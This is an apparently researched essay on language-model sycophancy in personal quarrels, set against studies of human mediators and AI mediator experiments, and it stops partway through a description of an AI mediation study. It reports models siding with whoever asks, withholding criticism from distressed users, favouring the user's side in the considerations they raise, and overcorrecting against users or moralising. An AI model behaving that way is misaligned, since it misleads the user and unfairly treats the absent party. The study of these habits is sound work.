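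These gaps are statistically significant but modest. The data don't show that a model exaggerates such a small preference, though one trained on many thousands of choices may well do so. They also don't explain why the model accepts the user's framing, which was the most common behavior in the paired quarrels. A simpler explanation may be that the model usually has only the user's description to go on.

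Commercial incentives could reinforce the habit if people return to assistants that agree with them. The experiments with users below give mixed evidence on this.

### Telling a model to be fair

Asking for a fair answer, the obvious remedy, can bias the verdict against the user. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or side with the user merely for having asked, its verdicts shifted against the user by 5.94 logits on average. In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift of that size would leave the user with about a 5% chance of winning. Someone who gave this instruction to avoid sycophancy could end up apologising for a quarrel that was not their fault.

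One gentler instruction told the model to ignore which party was the user, and another told it to estimate what it would say without that information. These reduced GPT-4.1's lean toward the user but didn't remove it. Qwen2.5-7B still favoured the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction. The models evidently couldn't estimate what they would have said without the information, much as people who know how a story ends find it hard to recall what they expected.

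Unlike a person, however, a language model can consult a copy of itself that was never told which side is the user's. The researchers gave this copy the same two accounts, labelled "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and passed its answer back to the original model. Consulting the copy left both models much less biased than any instruction had, but some bias remained because they followed the copy more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time overall, 83% when it sided with the user and 76% when it didn't.

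Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may be too strong, since a model could be treating its copy's answer as one opinion to combine with its own leaning. Either way, a developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the copy's answer unchanged. The models also rarely consulted a copy unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

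Maya could try the same thing by hand. She could open a fresh chat with no saved notes, paste in her account and Tom's, labeled "Person D" and "Person Q", and ask about the dispute without saying which one she is. This works only if she has a version of Tom's side that he would accept as his own. If she writes both accounts herself, or sends only her own, the story is as one-sided as before, even with her name hidden.

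Cheng and colleagues had little success with a simpler version of this idea. They rewrote first-person posts in the third person, so that the quarrel appeared to be someone else's. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both people fell from 40% to 35%, but Llama-3.3-70B's share rose from 67% to 68%. The effect may have been limited partly because a third-person story still presents its main character's side.

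The researchers also asked models to be less validating or more direct. The models then stopped affirming anyone, even people who deserved it. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't help much, because the models applied the instruction to nearly every post or hardly any. Further training worked better for some habits. The researchers used advice and forum posts to train Llama-3-8B to prefer an affirming reply where people had affirmed the poster and a non-affirming one where they hadn't. This substantially reduced validation and indirectness, but the equivalent training for framing was largely ineffective.

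Training models to give more weight to a particular value also reduced moral sycophancy. Emphasising responsibility worked best, lowering the rate to 23% in a test that allowed only yes-or-no answers. But a model trained this way might give consistent verdicts that still favour whoever appeals to responsibility, which Tom would be more likely to do than Maya.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports an even simpler remedy, which is to make the model begin its reply with "wait a minute". This makes the model more critical, but more criticism doesn't always mean better judgement, as GPT-4.1's overcorrection shows. An assistant that had been too kind to users who were at fault could become too harsh on users who weren't, and its average verdict across both groups might look balanced.

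Developers seem to face this trade-off with newer models too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for responses that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These measures aren't specific to quarrels, but they suggest that companies can reduce flattery and that they have to watch for the opposite fault when they do.

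### Upset users, long chats and saved memories

People who ask about a quarrel are often upset, and the assistant may know it. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, testing seven models on 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", as if the post were about a stranger, then sent the identical post as a user's own message. In their example, a man on jury duty recognises the defendant as someone who used to be unpleasant to him at college, doesn't disclose this and pushes the other jurors to convict. A model called this highly unethical when the man was presented as the narrator, but said that it might have been beneficial to disclose the connection when he was presented as the user.

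When the models judged the narrator to be in the wrong, they often withheld that judgement if the same person was the user. The share of such cases ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-5 at 40.6%. The models rarely blamed the user for something they had excused in the narrator, and Claude never did. This is evidence that the models aren't merely lenient, because they blamed the same person for the same act when that person wasn't the user. However, only the narrator version included a request for an evaluation, which may explain some of the difference.

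When Li and colleagues then told the models that the user had recently been feeling an emotion such as loneliness, distress, anger or joy, the models withheld even more of their critical judgements. Loneliness raised the share withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points and distress by 10.3. Joy raised it by 7.8, so much of the effect seems to come from the model being told about any emotion. A background note about distress had little effect on Claude, but when the user mentioned the distress in the conversation, Claude withheld 16 percentage points more. Maya, writing after a bad phone call, would probably mention her feelings in the conversation.

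The models' behavior is somewhat defensible, since a decent friend might also wait until the next morning to tell Maya that she was unfair to Tom. But the assistant may not get a later chance to tell her, as the friend would, because she may never ask it again.

Newer models look better in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a study of longer conversations. The researchers simulated 48,000 moral discussions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, using 200 dilemmas that each included a reason for an action and a reason against it. In some conversations, the simulated user also said "I think I should" or "I think I should not" do it. Another model rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

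When users stated a view, the advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6's advice didn't shift significantly. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn firm advice for an action into advice against it. The models adjusted their reasons as well as their conclusions, which Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. Some replies seemed worded to let the user go ahead with a clear conscience.

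The average effect is small compared with those in the earlier studies, but the designs differ too much for the comparison to show how much models have improved. These users stated an opinion about what to do next rather than defending something they had already done to another person, and the model had a reason for each side from the start.

The order of the reasons mattered more than the user's opinion. Reversing the order switched the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When the reasons came in separate messages, the later one had more influence. So Maya could unintentionally tilt the answer by explaining Tom's worries first and her own after the assistant replies. In a shared chat, whichever of them spoke last might have an advantage.

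An assistant may also have notes about Maya from earlier conversations. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles with details such as age, job and personality. On 250 quarrels in which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, the profiles made replies more validating and more hedged, but the models didn't accept the poster's framing more often or change whom they held responsible. On general requests for personal advice, models with a profile challenged the user's framing more than models without one.

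That is reassuring, but the profiles were random and the researchers had first rewritten each quarrel in neutral language. A real assistant's notes might instead contain two years of Maya's complaints about her brother. Models did worse when they had a position to defend in a debate. Profiles made them more open to the user's side, and one model, tested over ten rounds, gave up its position more often when the challenger cited supposed personal experience. If an assistant tells Maya that Tom has a point and she replies that she has cared for their mother for ten years, it may back down even though she has said nothing new about the risk.

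### What agreement does to the asker

A lean toward the asker would matter less if people ignored it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, that tested whether people do.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit post in which the forum had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a live chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions,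 about as often as commercial assistants do, or to disapprove of them.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much the ratings differed between the group that received endorsement and the group that didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
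|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Neither the tone nor the supposed source of a reply significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. They trusted replies from an AI less than replies from a person, but the AI's endorsement affected them just as much.

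Participants didn't seem to notice the lean either. Stanford reports that they rated the endorsing and disapproving AIs as equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One man had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model sided with him in language that sounded like analysis, saying that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

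The experiments had no group that went without advice or received a neutral reply, so the difference between the groups could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more apologetic, or both. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault. If a participant had been badly treated, a chatbot that disapproved of everything they did would have pushed them toward an apology they didn't owe. The results show that the verdict people get changes their view of a quarrel, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes that view compared with not asking at all.

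Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this criticism in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their study included a group that had no chat. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot for a few minutes, and everyone made a final choice.

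The chatbot favoured the user's leaning, but people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had talked to it than if they hadn't. The gap narrowed by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. When the experimenters told the chatbot to be even more supportive, the gap narrowed less, but it was still no wider than among people who had no chat.

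Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. Frequent AI users moved closer together than others did, which fits this explanation, since they would be more likely to expect flattery. People also found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But Cheng and colleagues found that people rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% better than disapproving ones and were more willing to come back. Both results can be true if people like some validation but get tired of more.

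There are good reasons to doubt that Maya would benefit in the same way. The thirty decisions included moral ones, but none was a quarrel, and nobody had to defend their conduct toward someone they knew. The chatbot was also given the whole problem, so even a slanted reply could include a useful point the person had missed. The information Maya most needs is Tom's side, which the assistant doesn't have. So the study is good evidence that a sycophantic assistant can still inform people, but weaker evidence that it will in a quarrel.

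### How much a verdict is worth

A lean toward the asker makes verdicts in the asker's favour less informative than verdicts against them. In the *Science* study, eleven models affirmed posters' actions in 51% of the cases where the Reddit forum had unanimously or mostly blamed them. Suppose 200 people consult such a model and half of them are at fault. If it clears 51 of those 100, and also clears 90 of the 100 who aren't at fault (an illustrative figure), it is right about 90 of the 141 people it clears (64%) and 49 of the 59 it blames (83%).

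The model then clears 141 people, 90 of whom (64%) deserve it. It blames 59 people, 49 of whom (83%) deserve it. If Maya first thought she and Tom were equally likely to be at fault, a verdict in her favour should make her only a little more confident, while a verdict against her should worry her more. But if she had told the assistant not to be sycophantic, it might have overcorrected, and she would have little idea how to interpret either verdict.

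The tendency to side with the person who asks weakens the case for verdicts based on one person's account. It is less of a problem when the assistant has both accounts and doesn't know which is the user's, because the verdict then can't depend on who asked. The verdict could still be wrong for other reasons, such as the order in which the assistant read the accounts.

### How a crux can lean

Naming the crux avoids declaring a winner, but an assistant can still describe the crux in a way that favours the asker. GPT-5 cleared both people in only 22% of the Reddit pairs, but it accepted both people's framing in 81%. Apparently, a model can become much more careful about its verdicts and still describe each quarrel in the asker's terms.

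Maya might read that she and Tom differ over "whether Mum's wishes still count once they become inconvenient", while Tom might read that they differ over "whether to risk Mum's life to avoid a hard decision". Each version looks like a crux and names no winner, but neither person could accept the other's version as a fair statement of what they believe. Tom doesn't think that his mother's wishes stop counting when they are inconvenient, and Maya doesn't think she is avoiding a decision.

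The assistant can also lean toward the user by choosing which considerations to mention. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by listing 201 considerations relevant to their thirty decisions and checking which ones the chatbot raised. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the user's side. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found a similar lean on average and no sign that the lean was growing over time.

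All of those considerations could be true and relevant. If Maya says she is leaning against the move, an assistant might mention her mother's wish, the upheaval of leaving home, the cost of care, the garden she loves and, last, the falls. It would find the crux among these, and Tom's exhaustion might never come up. If Tom asks instead, the list might start with the falls, the empty house at night and the strain on the family.

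An assistant might also test only one person's beliefs. It could truthfully tell Maya, "Tom would change his mind if he saw that the house was safer than he thinks," and leave out that she would oppose the move even if the risk were as high as he believes. She may then conclude that the argument will end once he learns the facts.

None of these studies asked a model to name a crux, so they don't show whether naming a crux would favor the asker less than giving a verdict does. There are reasons to expect that it would. An assistant that names a crux has to state something the other party believes, and Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the asker were less likely to mention the other person's perspective at all. Two people can also compare the cruxes they are given. Maya and Tom would learn nothing about their quarrel if each asked and was told they were right, but if one heard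 that it is about falls and the other that it is about their mother's wishes, they would at least have two claims to discuss. Researchers can make the same comparison by running a dispute twice, once with each person as the asker.

Even a crux worded fairly might mislead Maya. When Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies to their experiments, they found that people often took such replies as approval. Maya could read that she and Tom differ over how much their mother's wish should count, notice that the assistant hasn't criticised her, and conclude that it agrees with her. The assistant could reduce this risk by saying it hasn't judged who is right and has heard only her side. It could also put Tom's view in words he would accept, and ask Maya what would change her mind before discussing what would change his.

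## What human mediators do and how well it works

Courts and community centres have used human mediators for decades. Like an assistant talking with Maya and Tom, mediators have to decide whether to offer an opinion and how to describe each side fairly. Researchers have sat in on sessions and counted what the mediators did, so there is evidence about which habits help.

### Who decides

A judge decides a case, and the state enforces the decision whether or not the loser agrees. An arbitrator also decides, but usually has that power because the parties agreed in advance to accept the result. A mediator can only help the parties reach a settlement, and either party may refuse to settle. *Mediation in Small Claims Court* calls this distinction between consent and command the most significant difference between mediation and adjudication. According to *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small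 Claims Court* (Wissler, 1995), mediation explores the problem and possible solutions, while a court applies legal rules to decide who is liable.

An assistant's verdict is closer to a mediator's opinion than to a judge's ruling, because an assistant can't enforce it. If the assistant tells Maya that Tom is right, she can ignore it. Evidence about mediators who offer opinions is therefore relevant to whether assistants should give verdicts, and evidence about mediators who ask questions and restate views is relevant to whether assistants should name the crux.

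Few people in a dispute use a mediator. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports that formal mediation and arbitration conclude only about 1.6% of justice problems worldwide, and that people far more often negotiate an agreement themselves. Most research on mediators covers disputes that reached a court, and people who sue each other may differ from siblings who are still on speaking terms.

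### Riskin's grid

Mediators work in very different ways, and Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, proposed a grid for classifying them. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator helps the parties negotiate, while an evaluative one assesses things that matter to the outcome, such as the strength of each side's case. The other axis runs from narrow to broad and describes how much of the problem the mediation takes on. As Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* points out, Riskin began with this axis, although people mostly remember the other one. A mediator in each corner of the grid might say something like this to Maya and Tom:

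| | Narrow (should she move?) | Broad (how should the family look after her?) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | "What would each of you need to know before deciding about the home?" | "What do you want the next few years to be like, for her and for yourselves?" |
| Evaluative | "After two falls in one winter, I think Tom has the stronger case." | "I think you've left too much to Tom at night. Share the calls before you discuss a home." |

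Crux naming falls somewhere between facilitative and evaluative mediation. An assistant that says "You differ over whether her wish should decide" is making a judgement about the quarrel that could be wrong, though not about whose case is stronger. Crux naming also tends to be narrow, because a premise is a crux only in relation to a particular conclusion. If an assistant asks Maya and Tom only what would change their minds about the move, it may never learn that they resent how they have divided the work.

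### Positions and interests

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury distinguished people's positions, or what they demand, from their interests, or why they demand it. In one of their examples, two men in a library quarrel over whether a window should be open. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so the librarian opens a window in the next room.

Tom's position is that their mother should move. His interests may include her safety and a full night's sleep. Maya's position is that their mother should stay, and her interests may include her mother's garden and being able to drop in after work. A ground-floor flat near Maya's office, with a warden and a patch of garden, might suit them both without either having to admit being wrong about the house.

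Naming an interest is different from naming a crux, because people can satisfy an interest without changing their minds. But an interest can also lie behind a crux. Suppose Tom would drop his plan if he learned that someone else could take the night calls. His belief that the calls will always come to him is then a crux, but Maya has never disputed it, so an assistant that looked only for disagreements would miss it.

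Mediators who look only for interests can miss things too. If Maya and Tom can't find an alarm, carer or flat they both accept, they still have to decide whether their mother's wish should settle the matter.

### Restating a view until its owner accepts it

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Rogers suggested that each person in an argument must restate what the last speaker thought and felt, to that speaker's satisfaction, before replying. Many mediators do the restating themselves. Gary Friedman and Jack Himmelstein, who train mediators, call this "looping." The mediator says what a person seems to mean, asks whether that is right, and tries again until the person says yes.

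Suppose a mediator tells Tom, "You think the house is too dangerous for her." Tom says that's not quite right, because he could accept the danger if somebody were there. The mediator tries, "You're afraid she'll lie on the floor all night and nobody will come," and Tom says yes. He is worried about how long his mother would wait for help, as well as how likely she is to fall. An alarm could shorten the wait, but a mediator who had settled for the first version would have sent the family to have the stairs assessed.

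Restating also works with Maya. She rejects "You think she'll be fine" and accepts "You know she may fall, and you think she would still choose to be at home." Tom can still disagree, but he can no longer answer by telling her to stop pretending.

A restatement can be unfair even if the person accepts it. Tom might happily accept "You're the only one who takes her safety seriously", which accuses his sister of not doing so. A mediator with both of them in the room would hear her objection at once, but an assistant talking only to Tom would not.

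### What Maryland's mediators did

The most detailed evidence comes from two reports by the Maryland courts. For one, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), researchers observed the mediation of 134 custody disputes with 270 participants in three counties. They sorted the mediators' behaviour into types, such as asking for a solution or giving an opinion, and calculated each type's share of the total. Participants answered the same questions before the mediation, straight afterwards and about seven months later. The researchers also checked court records for the following year.

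*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) used much the same method for small claims and landlord-tenant disputes mediated on the day of trial. Both studies grouped techniques that mediators tended to use together and adjusted for differences between cases, such as how hostile the participants were.

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), written for the American Bar Association, reviewed 47 studies from four decades, including these two. The table shows which outcomes were associated with greater use of each technique.

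| Technique | Maryland custody cases | Maryland small claims | Wissler's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the parties for their own solutions | More agreements, and each parent felt better understood | More agreements and fewer returns to court for enforcement | Generally more settlements, and no reported harm |
| Reflecting back feelings and interests | Better cooperation months later, but fewer agreements on the day | More people said the other party took responsibility and apologised | Better or unchanged relationships, with mixed effects on settlement |
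| Offering opinions or solutions | No significant effect | Less satisfaction with the outcome months later | More settlements or no effect, with mixed effects on relationships |
| Directing or pressing the parties | The mediator seemed less respectful and more one-sided, and parents filed more hostile motions | Not a separate group | Often more settlements or no effect, sometimes fewer, and worse or unchanged relationships |
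| Meeting the parties separately | A better opinion of the mediator, but less hope of working with the other parent | More people felt pressured, and more returned to court for enforcement | More settlements in labour disputes only, and worse or unchanged relationships |

Asking for solutions has the best record. The mediator asks what each person would suggest, summarises the suggestions and checks how they would work. *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, Eisenberg and Walter's journal version of the small-claims research, also found that this approach had the broadest range of benefits. In the custody cases, though, the benefits had faded by the later interviews.

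Reflecting was the only group of techniques with lasting benefits in the custody cases. Parents whose mediators reflected more were more likely to say, months later, that they worked well as a team and were willing to consider the other's perspective. They were less likely to leave the session with an agreement, but no less likely to get a consent order, which is a court's approval of terms the parents have agreed on. Parents often reached agreement only after mediation. Of all the custody cases, 40% left mediation with no agreement, but only 14% ended without even a partial consent order. When mediators both reflected and asked for solutions, the combined effect on agreements was positive. An assistant that helps Maya and Tom understand each other may also need to ask what they want to do next.

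The evidence on mediators' opinions is less encouraging for verdicts, but it doesn't rule them out. Wissler lists twelve studies in which evaluations or opinions had no effect on settlement, eight in which they increased it and one in which they reduced it. Some studies appear in more than one group. The results also don't show consistently whether suggesting solutions helps when the parties are hostile. In one study of labour disputes, suggestions were associated with fewer settlements when hostility was high. In a study of varied disputes, they were associated with more settlements when hostility was high and fewer when it was low.

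Nearly all these results are correlations, and mediators adapt to the people they work with. A mediator may press a stubborn couple harder, and that couple may also be less likely to settle, which would make pressure look harmful even if it had no effect. The Maryland researchers adjusted for some of this, but they also tested each technique against many outcomes, so a few of their results may be due to chance. Wissler found that no technique had the same effect in every study and warned against calling any of them "best practice" based on a single study.

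The custody study couldn't compare mediated cases with unmediated ones, because Maryland sends all eligible cases to mediation. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, made that comparison for small claims. It surveyed more than 400 people, about half of whom had tried mediation or a similar settlement conference. The rest went to trial on days when no mediator was available. People who had tried mediation had better attitudes toward the other party, even if they hadn't settled. But they had agreed to try it, while some of the comparison group might have refused. Also, only 8% of those surveyed were in dispute with a family member other than a current or former spouse.

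Resolution Systems Institute's *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* describes a study with a stronger design, in which Robert Emery and colleagues randomly assigned custody cases to mediation or the traditional route and followed the families for twelve years. Parents who lived apart from their children stayed more involved with them if they had mediated. This is good evidence that a few hours of mediation can have lasting effects, though it doesn't show which part of the mediation helped.

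### How the researchers would classify a crux

The Maryland categories don't include "naming the crux", but their definitions suggest that its classification would depend heavily on the mediator's wording. Saying "Maya, it sounds as if what matters most to you is that she decides" counts as reflecting, because it names the value behind Maya's position. Telling Maya what Tom thinks counts as explaining one party to the other, which belongs to the directing group. A confident conclusion about what they have both said, such as "You differ over whether her wish should decide," would probably count as an opinion.

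A separating question would probably belong to the most successful group. "Suppose a therapist put the risk at one in two. What would you want to happen?" asks people what they would do in a particular future situation, and the researchers counted such questions as asking for solutions. An assistant therefore has some reason to ask questions rather than announce the crux, apart from the chance that it has misidentified the crux.

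The classification can't settle the question, because the directing group also includes enforcing rules of behaviour and openly supporting one side, and either could explain why people disliked it. Explaining one party to the other made up only about 1% of what the custody mediators did, and naming a value or goal about 2%, while asking for and summarising solutions made up 24%. Even the evidence for reflecting is weak evidence about naming values in particular.

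With Maya alone, an assistant can hardly avoid explaining Tom to her, but it can at least present his view as a guess.

### Why people accept decisions they lose

Researchers who study procedural justice ask why people sometimes accept a decision that goes against them. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker showed in experiments that people care about the procedure as well as the result. One explanation is that people want to speak because they hope to influence the decision. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this by setting students a target for a task. Some students gave their views before the experimenter fixed the target, some gave them only afterwards, when nothing could change, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

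Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago. When people had dealt with the police or the courts, their view of those authorities depended heavily on whether officials had listened, shown respect and seemed unbiased, and less on whether people got the result they wanted.

By this standard, Maya's brother Tom is unlikely to accept a verdict that she gets on her own. The assistant never listened to him, so he has no reason to accept its verdict, however sound. A verdict given after both had spoken in a shared chat might be more acceptable, particularly if each could recognise their own argument in it. Naming the crux also has an advantage here, because the assistant has to include Tom's view.

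But a procedure can feel fair without being fair. In the earlier experiments with flattering and critical chatbots, participants rated the two equally objective. If an assistant listened warmly to Maya and then gave her a bad verdict, she might accept it more easily because she felt heard. Some researchers have also found that people resent a chance to speak if they later decide it was a sham, so asking Tom for his side after telling Maya she is right could make matters worse.

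### The first story told

Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin challenged the idea of the neutral mediator in *Practice and Paradox* (1991), a study of community mediation. The mediators thought neutrality meant having no bias and keeping an equal distance from both parties. Cobb and Rifkin examined what happened to the parties' stories. The person who spoke first usually appeared as the victim and cast the other as the wrongdoer. The second person then denied or excused what the first had described, which kept the discussion on the first person's story. A mediator could give both people equal time and summarise them accurately, and still give the first speaker an advantage.

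If Maya begins with "Tom wants to put Mum away", Tom will probably start by insisting that he isn't getting rid of anyone, and a fair-minded listener might conclude that their crux is whether the move counts as abandonment. If Tom begins with "Maya won't admit that the house is dangerous", she will defend the house, and the crux will seem to be how dangerous it is.

In a private chat, the asker's story is the first and only one the assistant reads. In a shared chat, an assistant could ask Maya and Tom to write their accounts separately and say what they want for their mother before they respond to each other. It would still have to read one account first. The models that Tennant and colleagues tested gave more weight to whichever reason came last, so an assistant may lean toward the second story, unlike a human mediator, who leans toward the first. Reading the accounts in both orders would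 at least show whether the order changed its answer.

Cobb and Rifkin wanted mediators to help each person tell a story in which that person had a legitimate role, even if this meant interrupting the first story, because they didn't think mediators could solve this problem by staying out of the way. Their approach gives the mediator a good deal of influence and assumes that both people deserve a legitimate role. If one has plainly wronged the other, helping the wrongdoer tell a better story isn't neutral either.

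### Mediators who know the family

Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach, in *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (1991), questioned whether a mediator has to be neutral. North American practice favours an outsider with no ties to either side, but in Central America they found another type, the "insider-partial". In Nicaragua, for example, church leaders with close ties to the people in the conflict helped the Sandinista government negotiate with indigenous leaders from the Atlantic coast. People accepted these mediators because they trusted them personally and because the mediators would have to live with the results.

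Maya and Tom may have an aunt who has always been closer to Maya but whom Tom trusts to be honest. She knows about the grandmother, can visit the house and will still be at family dinners next year. An assistant has none of these advantages. If it has saved two years of Maya's complaints, it is partial to her without having earned Tom's trust. It might help more by asking Maya if there is someone both she and Tom would listen to.

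The Maryland small-claims study also suggests that a mediator's identity may matter, not just their technique. Participants were more likely to say that they and the other party had listened to each other if at least one mediator shared their race, even after the researchers adjusted for the techniques used. This doesn't show that the mediators were partial.

### When one party is afraid or much weaker

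Mediation assumes that people can refuse a bad settlement. In *Against Settlement* (1984), the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that they often can't. A poorer party may accept too little because they need the money now or can't afford a trial. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), Trina Grillo argued that compulsory custody mediation could harm women in particular. Mediators often discouraged anger and talk of past wrongs, which could silence someone whose best argument was what the other person had done.

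Abuse makes these problems worse. A frightened person may agree to anything in front of the person they fear, and the mediator may record it as consent. Maryland exempts abuse cases from its compulsory custody mediation, so we can learn little about them from the results above. Maryland Rules' *Md. Fam. Law. Actions. 9-205* requires recent training programmes for court-designated family mediators to cover how to identify and respond to power imbalances and intimidation.

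Naming the crux can do harm when one partner controls the other, even if the crux is accurate. Suppose a husband reads all his wife's messages and she objects. Telling them they differ over how much privacy married people should have may be true, but it makes his control over her sound like one of two reasonable opinions. An assistant may need to set the crux aside and talk about her safety. A human mediator can ask her in private whether she feels safe, but if an assistant asks in a shared chat, her husband can read the question.

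Maya and Tom aren't afraid of each other, but their mother may have less power than either of them. If they agree on a flat that suits Tom's sleep and Maya's commute, both may feel the process was fair, but they may have made the decision without her. Carefully restating their views to each other wouldn't correct that.

### One mediator, one room

When Maya talks to an assistant alone, the conversation resembles a mediator's private meeting with one party, except that a mediator would then talk to Tom too. In the Maryland custody cases, parents who spent a larger share of the mediation in private meetings thought better of the mediator but became less hopeful about the dispute and about working with the other parent. An assistant could have the same effect on Maya, leaving her feeling understood but more pessimistic about her brother.

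That comparison probably rests on a small number of cases, since private meetings took up only about 2% of the time on average. Shack (2016) also notes in *Maryland Research Offers Insight into What Works (And What Doesn't)* that the researchers didn't examine what mediators did in these meetings, which might matter more than whether the meetings took place. Wissler's review supports her point, finding that private meetings before a mediation were associated with more settlements and less conflict when mediators used them to build trust, but not when they used them to push a proposal. An assistant may similarly do more good by helping Maya prepare for a conversation with Tom than by persuading her of a plan he hasn't heard.

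Reflecting may lose much of its value in a private chat. When a mediator restates Maya's view, Tom hears it too, in calmer words than hers, and Maya sees him listening. This may explain some of the benefit in the custody cases. If an assistant restates her view while Tom is at work, that may clarify her thinking, but Tom doesn't hear it. She could send him the restatement, though he might not welcome a summary from an AI his sister had briefed.

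Tom also hasn't consented, and he may not know that an assistant is discussing him. Parents in Maryland may have to attend mediation, but they know it is happening and can refuse the terms. All 47 studies in Wissler's review involved people meeting in person, so they can't show whether typed restatements work as well. Experiments with AI mediators have begun to address that question.

Asking for solutions should carry over more easily to AI assistants. An assistant can ask Maya what she would be willing to try for a month, what Tom might suggest, and what would have to happen for each idea to work. It can also tell her in advance what kind of help it will give. In one study of civil cases, mediators who evaluated the parties' arguments had their highest settlement rate when they had said at the start that they would. When Maya asks "Who is right?", an assistant could first ask whether she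 wants its opinion or help with what to say to Tom, since she may not have decided.

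## Experiments with AI mediators

An AI mediator could help Maya and Tom by naming a disputed premise ("You differ over whether her wish should decide"), proposing a trade ("Would Tom wait six months if Maya took the night calls?"), calming them down ("You're both frightened for her"), or drafting a statement of common ground ("You both want her at home for as long as that's safe enough"). Researchers have mostly tested the last three. Success at one doesn't imply success at another, because two people can calm down or agree on a statement without learning what divides them.

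### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put an AI mediator into live arguments. In their invented dispute, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue about the refund, the reviews and who should apologise. After eight messages, either side can propose a deal or walk away.

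The sellers were 164 people in the United States, and GPT-4o played every buyer. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. For the AI mediator, a small model rated how much the dispute needed help after each message, and a larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message if the rating was high enough. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

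| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Someone walked away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Chances to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | |

The AI did best at calming people. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI spoke to 0.18 after. It didn't fall reliably after a human mediator spoke, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. Another model produced these ratings, which agreed moderately well with human ratings of anger but hardly at all with those of fear or sadness. Sellers may also sound calmer just because the AI has asked them a practical question, such as one about return postage.

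To measure joint gains, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the issues. A side's score was the sum, over all the issues, of its points for an issue multiplied by how far it got its way, from 0 to 1. They measured the room for a good trade as

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|),

where b and s are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. The result is 0 if the two sides have the same priorities and 1 if they care about entirely different things.

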